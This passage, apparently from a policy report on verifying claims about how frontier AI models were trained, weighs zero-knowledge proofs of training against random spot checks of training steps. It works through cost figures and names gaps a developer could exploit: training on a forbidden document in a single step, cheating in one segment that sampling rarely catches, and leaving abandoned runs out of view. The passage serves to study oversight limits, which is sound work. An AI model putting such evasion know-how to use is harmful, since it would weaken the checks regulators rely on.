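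Researchers have built such proofs only for much smaller jobs than frontier training. *VRMaaS* (2026) cites two examples: zkDL, which covers the training of neural networks, and VeriLoRA, which covers fine-tuning a language model with a small add-on. zkDL's experiments used networks with around 10 million parameters, and Maverick has 40,000 times as many. The main obstacle is the amount of computing a proof requires. The training run in the earlier example used 10,000 chips for 29 days. If proving it took 72 times as much computing as the training itself, the same chips would need nearly six years.

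Checking a random sample of steps would take far less work, and would work well against a developer that had misreported a large part of the run. It works badly for claims that certain data was left out, because a developer can train on a forbidden document in a single step. If a developer divided its run into 10,000 segments and cheated in one, checking 300 of them would catch it only 3% of the time.

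Even a complete proof that the model was trained on a particular file of questions and answers wouldn't show whether a person or a rival's model had written them. It also wouldn't reveal abandoned training runs, because those aren't among the steps that produced the finished weights.
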